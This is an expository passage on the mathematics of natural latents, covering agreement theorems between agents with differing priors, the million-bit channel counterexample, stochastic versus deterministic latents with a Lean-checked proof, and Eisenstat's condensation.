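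The test shows that the bounds can be small enough to be informative on real data. It is weak evidence that different minds converge, because both runs used the same program, the same flowers and the same four features. The program also treats the features as independent within each cluster, so mediation holds exactly in the model whether or not it holds for irises. The bounds also apply only if both agents make the same predictions about new flowers, but the two runs' predictions differed slightly, and the calculation ignores that difference.

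The semantics post also leaves open how two agents would choose the same features. This gap corresponds to the bar post's assumption about individual drinks. Wentworth and Lorell think the two methods are closely related and suggest unifying them, or at least trying each in the other's setting.

### What agents care about and how they perceive

Neither method takes into account what an agent wants. The LessWrong reviewer thought this was a limitation, because agents care about some features much more than others and so will find different categories useful. Suppose two cocktails differ only in that one contains almond syrup. The difference might take 20 bits to describe out of 10,000, and an agent that tolerates small errors would put both in one category. But those 20 bits matter more than all the rest to a customer with a nut allergy. The reviewer suggested that rate-distortion theory might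 help. It is a branch of information theory for calculating how short a description can be when some errors matter more than others.

Researchers in the programme usually reply that natural abstractions carry information relevant to many things in many places, so they are likely to be relevant to whatever a given agent cares about. This is plausible for the difference between a drink and a giraffe, but less convincing for the almond syrup, which is relevant to very little except the allergy.

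A commenter on the semantics post doubted that anyone could characterise human concepts except as whatever the human brain's learning algorithm produces. As evidence, the commenter said that "behind" implies a viewer with a perspective, "contaminate" implies preferences, and "salient" implies a spotlight of attention. The commenter also cited "edge" and "dappled", which depend on how the visual cortex processes images, and "butterfingers", which depends on a capacity for analogy.

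Wentworth accepted some of these examples and disputed others. He regarded "edge" and "dappled" as specific to vision rather than to the human brain, because researchers found such features early on in artificial networks trained on images, and he expected the same of "behind". He thought one could describe a spotlight of attention without modelling most of the human learning algorithm. He conceded more about "contaminate" and other words that involve values. An alien mind might acquire such concepts to understand people, but it would probably have to model much of how people learn, which is close to what the commenter had claimed. He also agreed that analogy makes up a large part of language and seems central to human learning. He considered the list among the most useful criticisms he had received in four years of work on natural abstractions.

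The evidence from image networks only partly answers the commenter, who had already noted that people separate texture from edges in a way that some of those networks do not. Another commenter pointed out that people have more concepts than they can communicate, and can communicate more concepts than they have words for. This narrows the disagreement, because natural latents could limit which concepts two minds can share, while values and senses determine which of these they name. The bar story avoids the issue because its customer only wants a drink that holds no surprises, and so has no reason to care about the almond syrup beyond the 20 bits it takes to describe.

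## What if the agents have different priors or only roughly agree?

So far the customer and the bartender have measured the length of their descriptions on the same computer, TM. For a Solomonoff inductor, the choice of computer amounts to a prior, because an explanation gets more weight the shorter its program is on that computer. Two inductors with different computers therefore start with different expectations. In a footnote to *A Solomonoff Inductor Walks Into a Bar*, Wentworth and Lorell allow for this by adding the length, in bits, of a program that simulates one computer on the other to the theorem's error terms.

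Suppose a 200-bit interpreter lets either computer run the other's programs. Adding the interpreter to the bartender's best description makes it run on the customer's computer, at a length 200 bits greater. For the same reason, the customer's best description can be at most 200 bits shorter than the bartender's. A summary that is ideal for the bartender is therefore within 400 bits of ideal for the customer. The proof counts this redundancy error twice, so a program of about 800 bits, plus the logarithmic term, can compute the bartender's summary from the customer's. This guarantee is useful for a recipe of 10,000 bits. If the interpreter took 5,000 bits, the limit would be 20,000 bits, which is too loose to be useful because a program that long could contain the whole recipe.

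More glasses of the same drink don't help, because the recipe stays at 10,000 bits. Neth (2022), in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, notes that the predictions of inductors with different computers converge as data accumulate, a common answer to the complaint that the choice of computer is arbitrary. But agents can make the same predictions and still have no category in common. There is also no limit on how long an interpreter one computer may need to simulate another. An engineer could design a computer that prints a particular long string whenever it reads a single 1, and an interpreter for that computer would have to contain the string. The footnote therefore applies to two agents as long as neither has much built-in specialised knowledge that the other lacks.

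### A guarantee of translation

In September 2025, Wentworth and Lorell published the corresponding theorem for agents that reason with probabilities. Alice and Bob each model two observables, X₁ and X₂, using their own latent. They assign the same probability to every combination of values of X₁ and X₂, and in each model, the latent mediates between X₁ and X₂. Under these assumptions, Alice can guarantee that her latent is a function of Bob's, whichever mediating latent he uses, if and only if hers is natural.

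The "if" part is the pipe argument behind the string theorem, with Bob's latent as the pipe.

The "only if" part holds because Bob can use either X₁ or X₂ as his latent. X₁ mediates trivially, because someone who knows X₁ learns nothing more about X₂ from seeing X₁ again, and the same argument works for X₂. If Alice's latent is a function of every latent Bob might use, it must be a function of X₁ and also of X₂, which is the redundancy condition. Her latent already mediates by assumption, so it is natural. Without that assumption, she could satisfy the guarantee with a constant that explains none of the dependence between X₁ and X₂, because a constant is a function of any latent.

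Bob's latent may contain much information that Alice cannot compute from hers. The translation works in both directions only if his latent is also natural.

When the conditions hold approximately, the uncertainty about Alice's latent given Bob's is at most the mediation error plus twice the redundancy error. In Wentworth and Lorell's example, Carol flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, notes which side came up more often, and then does it again. The flips are independent given the bias, so the mediation error is zero. The second batch leaves about 0.058 bits of uncertainty about which side came up more often in the first, mostly because of coins that are nearly fair. By the bound above, someone who knows the bias has at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about which side it was.

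The theorem has no such allowance for Alice and Bob making slightly different predictions, and a counterexample shows that no simple allowance is possible.

### The million-bit channel

Wentworth had published the counterexample in June 2024, a month before the bar story, in *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures*. A channel takes in a million random bits, X, and outputs a million bits, Y. If the channel works, Y is a copy of X, and X is an exact natural latent over X and Y. If it is broken, Y is unrelated noise, and the only natural latent is the empty one. Alice assigns a probability of 2^−50 to the channel being broken, and Bob assigns the same probability to it working.

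The Kullback–Leibler divergence is the usual measure of how far apart two sets of predictions are. It is the average evidence, in bits, that an observation gives for the first set over the second if the first is right. Between Alice's and Bob's predictions it is about 50 bits in each direction, which is small for a system of two million bits.

Alice can use X as her latent. It mediates exactly, and the small chance of a broken channel adds less than a billionth of a bit to the redundancy error. Bob can use the empty latent, whose only error is a mediation error of about the same size. Both latents are therefore almost perfectly natural, even though Alice's contains a million bits and Bob's contains none.

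The mismatch is worse with a channel of 2^50 bits and a doubt of 2^−100. The errors shrink to about 2^−50 bits and the divergence is only 100 bits, but the latents differ by 2^50 bits. A small divergence therefore doesn't usefully limit how much two agents' natural latents can differ.

### Is a sudden change of concept a fault?

Several commenters questioned whether a theory of concepts should rule out this behaviour. One imagined a short paper reporting an experiment that decides between two rival theories of neural activity. Reading the paper might give a neuroscientist only a few bits of evidence and still change how they divide up the brain. The evidence needed to overturn a set of concepts doesn't have to grow with the size of the system. Another commenter compared the effect to a phase change, but wanted such tipping points to be rare.

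Alice and Bob also don't roughly agree in any ordinary sense, since each gives odds of about a quadrillion to one against what the other expects. Wentworth and Lorell concede that the divergence may be the wrong measure of closeness, but they are reluctant to give it up because they hope to connect the theory to information theory and thermodynamics, where it is the natural measure of error.

A third commenter doubted that a realistic agent would look for one latent over the whole mixture. People with two incompatible hypotheses usually keep a set of concepts for each and weigh the hypotheses against each other. This reply seems the most promising because Alice and Bob have the same two hypotheses, and their natural latents match exactly within each one. They could talk about the channel without difficulty and would disagree only about whether it works.

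Another remedy keeps the single latent but builds it by resampling. Each agent uses its own predictions to draw a new value of X given Y and a new value of Y given X, then takes the pair as the latent. Alice's pair almost always contains the message, while Bob's is almost always noise, with a tiny chance of containing the message. The agents still disagree about which values to expect, and their latents differ by about a million bits in what they usually reveal. But for a given value of the latent, their conclusions about the channel differ by only about 100 bits on average.

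In July 2024 Wentworth and Lorell proved a general bound for latents built by resampling. They called it mediocre because it grows with the number of observables, though that matters little when there are only two or three.

*A Robust Natural Latent Over A Mixed Distribution Is Natural* (2024) offers a stricter test, which is whether a latent stays natural when the weights on the hypotheses shift. A latent that passes is approximately natural under each hypothesis separately. The motivating example is redness, which should be the same concept whether someone is looking at a marker or a car. For redundancy, the error under one hypothesis is at most the error under the mixture divided by that hypothesis's weight. In Alice's case, this bound is a billionth of a bit divided by 2^−50, or about a million bits, so a latent can have a tiny error under the mixture and still fail completely under the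 unlikely hypothesis. Neither agent's latent passes the test for the channel, because X fails when the channel is broken and the empty latent fails when the channel works. One latent that passes equals X when the two strings match and is empty otherwise. Its errors never add up to much more than two bits, whatever the weights.

### Why fixed strings fare better

Now suppose Alice and Bob are Solomonoff inductors who have already seen the input and the output, which are identical strings. Specifying a broken channel takes 50 extra bits on Alice's computer, and specifying a working one takes 50 extra bits on Bob's.

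| | Length for Alice | Length for Bob |
|---|---|---|
| The output is a copy of the input | 1,000,000 | 1,000,050 |
| The strings are unrelated | 2,000,050 | 2,000,000 |

Both agents choose the first description and end up with the same million-bit summary. If the output had been noise, both would have treated the strings as unrelated and kept an empty summary. Their opposite priors add only about 50 bits of error. Wentworth thinks the best available way to handle tiny mixtures is to add any difference between two inductors' priors to the error.

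The solution requires both agents to have the same observations, as another researcher pointed out in a discussion of the 2025 theorem. In the probabilistic version, Alice and Bob would also have come to agree if they had watched the channel run once, since a million matching bits would overwhelm a prior of 2^−50. The string version avoids this disagreement because its summaries describe what the agents have seen, while a latent in the probabilistic version has to cover everything they think they might see. The assumption of identical observations is only approximately true in the bar, because the customer and the bartender stand on opposite sides of the counter.

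### Latents that nobody can pin down

The 2025 theorem uses a strict form of redundancy, in which either observable alone nearly determines the latent. Such latents are called "deterministic". Wentworth and Lorell's original definition was looser. Someone who has seen X₁ may still be uncertain about a "stochastic" natural latent, as long as X₂ would tell them almost nothing more about it.

In an example from the discussion of *$500 Bounty Problem* (2025), a coin has a label that gives its exact bias. Someone tosses the coin 200 times and counts the heads, then does the same again. The label mediates between the two counts, and they estimate it about equally well. But neither count reveals the label's later digits, so the label fails the strict condition. The commenter who gave the example suggested using only the label's first binary digit, which roughly shows whether the bias is above or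 below a half. Either count usually reveals that digit. However, if every bias is equally likely beforehand, the counts share about 2.7 bits of information, and one binary digit can account for at most one bit.

Even under the looser definition, the full label isn't perfect. *Approximate Natural Latents Have Exact Prices* (2026) explains that a second batch of equal size halves the variance of the estimate, which adds about half a bit of information whatever the batch size. The post also considers two cameras in opposite corners of a room, whose signals follow a joint bell curve. If the correlation between them is 0.8, every latent has at least one error of about 0.16 bits or more. This minimum rises towards 0.21 bits as the views become more alike, and falls to zero only when they are identical.

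Stochastic latents also give a weaker guarantee of agreement. Bob could add a string of private coin flips to a natural latent, and it would still meet the looser definition. Alice's latent might carry the same information about the observables, but she could not compute Bob's coin flips from it. Wentworth and Lorell therefore wanted to show that whenever a good stochastic latent exists, a deterministic one that is nearly as good also exists. This is easy to show when the conditions hold exactly. The possible outcomes can be divided into blocks so that each observable determines the block and the observables are independent within each block, which makes the block's label a deterministic natural latent.

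The approximate case was much harder. Wentworth and Lorell offered the $500 bounty for a proof in April 2025, and that August they published their own proof in *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)*. They first used resampling to make one of the conditions hold exactly. They then improved the latent until no error could shrink without another growing, and merged all of its values that had the same implications for the observables.

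Alfred Harwood and Jeremy Gillen studied the proof in a project at Dovetail, an agent foundations research group. After about 20 hours of work, they found that the proof fails because its resampling step could increase the error without limit. In *Small Steps Towards Proving Stochastic → Deterministic Natural Latent* (2026), they report that they couldn't repair it but still believed the conjecture. In their numerical searches over small examples, the total error of the best deterministic latent was never more than about 1.82 times that of the best stochastic one. They suggested that an automated theorem prover might settle the question within a year or two.

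Seven months later, in August 2026, Lorell published a new proof after about a month of work with large language models. It is written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The proof shows that for any two observables with finitely many values, some deterministic latent has a total error of at most 1,771 times that of any stochastic latent. It also settled a version of the conjecture that another researcher had independently written in Lean.

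Readers soon lowered the constant to 698 and then to 96, and one extended the result to any number of observables, with a bound that depends on how many there are. The constant cannot go below about 1.95. With a constant of 96, if a stochastic latent has a total error of 0.01 bits, then a deterministic latent exists with a total error below one bit. That bound is useful if the observables share thousands of bits, but not for the two cameras, whose signals share only about 0.7 bits. Lorell judged the proof too ugly to write out in prose, so it is not yet clear from the proof why the result is true.

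The theorem limits the sum of the errors. Claude Opus 5, an AI model, found a counterexample to a stronger version that a reader had hoped for, in which the deterministic latent mediates at least as well as the stochastic one and its redundancy error is at most a fixed multiple of the stochastic latent's. Let X be a fair coin flip and Y a noisy copy of it, and let the latent reveal X one time in a thousand and otherwise reveal nothing. This improves mediation very slightly and adds a very small redundancy error. A deterministic latent can't reveal something only occasionally, so any that achieves the same improvement has at least 1,000 times as much redundancy error.

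The bar theorem never depended on the conjecture, because its proof follows *(Approximately) Deterministic Natural Latents*, which doesn't use it. A summary in the bar theorem is a definite string that a short program can compute from each observation, which makes it the counterpart of a deterministic latent. The 2025 translation theorem is also about deterministic latents, and the flaw didn't affect it. For a year, though, Wentworth and Lorell couldn't be sure that they could ignore stochastic latents without losing generality.

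### Condensation

Sam Eisenstat's theory of condensation is a rival account of when two agents have the same latents. A natural latent is a single summary, whereas a condensation can have a separate latent for every group of observables. Each latent helps produce only the observables in its group.

The two gins and two whiskies on which the bar post's method failed show the difference. A condensation has one latent for the 5,000 bits about spirits that all four glasses share, one for the 3,000 further bits the gins share, one for the 3,000 further bits the whiskies share, and one per glass for the 1,000 bits unique to it. To score such a model on any set of observables, Eisenstat adds up the information in every latent that helps produce at least one of them. The total is never less than the information in the observables themselves, and a condensation is perfect if the two are equal for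 every set. The total for one gin is 5,000 + 3,000 + 1,000 = 9,000 bits, exactly what it contains. The total for all four glasses is 15,000 bits, which is also exact.

The score penalises models that entangle unrelated details. An agent could record the first gin in full and describe each later glass by its differences from the most similar earlier one. The four glasses together would still take 15,000 bits: 9,000 for the first gin, 1,000 for the second gin, 4,000 for the first whisky and 1,000 for the second whisky. But describing the first whisky alone would take 13,000 bits, 9,000 for the gin and 4,000 for the differences, although the whisky contains only 9,000 bits.

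Condensation also works for the strings AB, BC and CA, which have no natural latent. It gives each block its own latent, shared by the two strings that contain that block. So it can describe drinks with overlapping ingredients without needing background knowledge to remove the overlap.

This flexibility makes the agreement between agents looser. Even if Alice and Bob both have perfect condensations, their latents for the gins may not match. Alice might store the 3,000 bits about gin as they are, while Bob flips each one whose corresponding bit about spirits is a 1. Each would then need the latent for spirits to translate the other's gin latent. Eisenstat's theorem guarantees that the agents' latents for a group match once each agent combines them with the latents for all larger groups that contain it. In imperfect condensations, information can leak into neighbouring latents, so an agent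 may need a somewhat wider collection to recover the other's concept.

A comparison from March 2026 shows that any natural latent yields a condensation with at most twice the error, and that the agreement theorem for natural latents is a special case of Eisenstat's. Conversely, collecting every latent in a condensation that affects more than one glass gives a weak natural latent, which an agent can recover from all the glasses but one. This is an ordinary natural latent if no smaller group of the glasses has shared information of its own.

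The first of these results means that tiny mixtures cause the same problem for condensation. Alice's and Bob's latents for the million-bit channel both turn into almost perfect condensations that still differ by a million bits.
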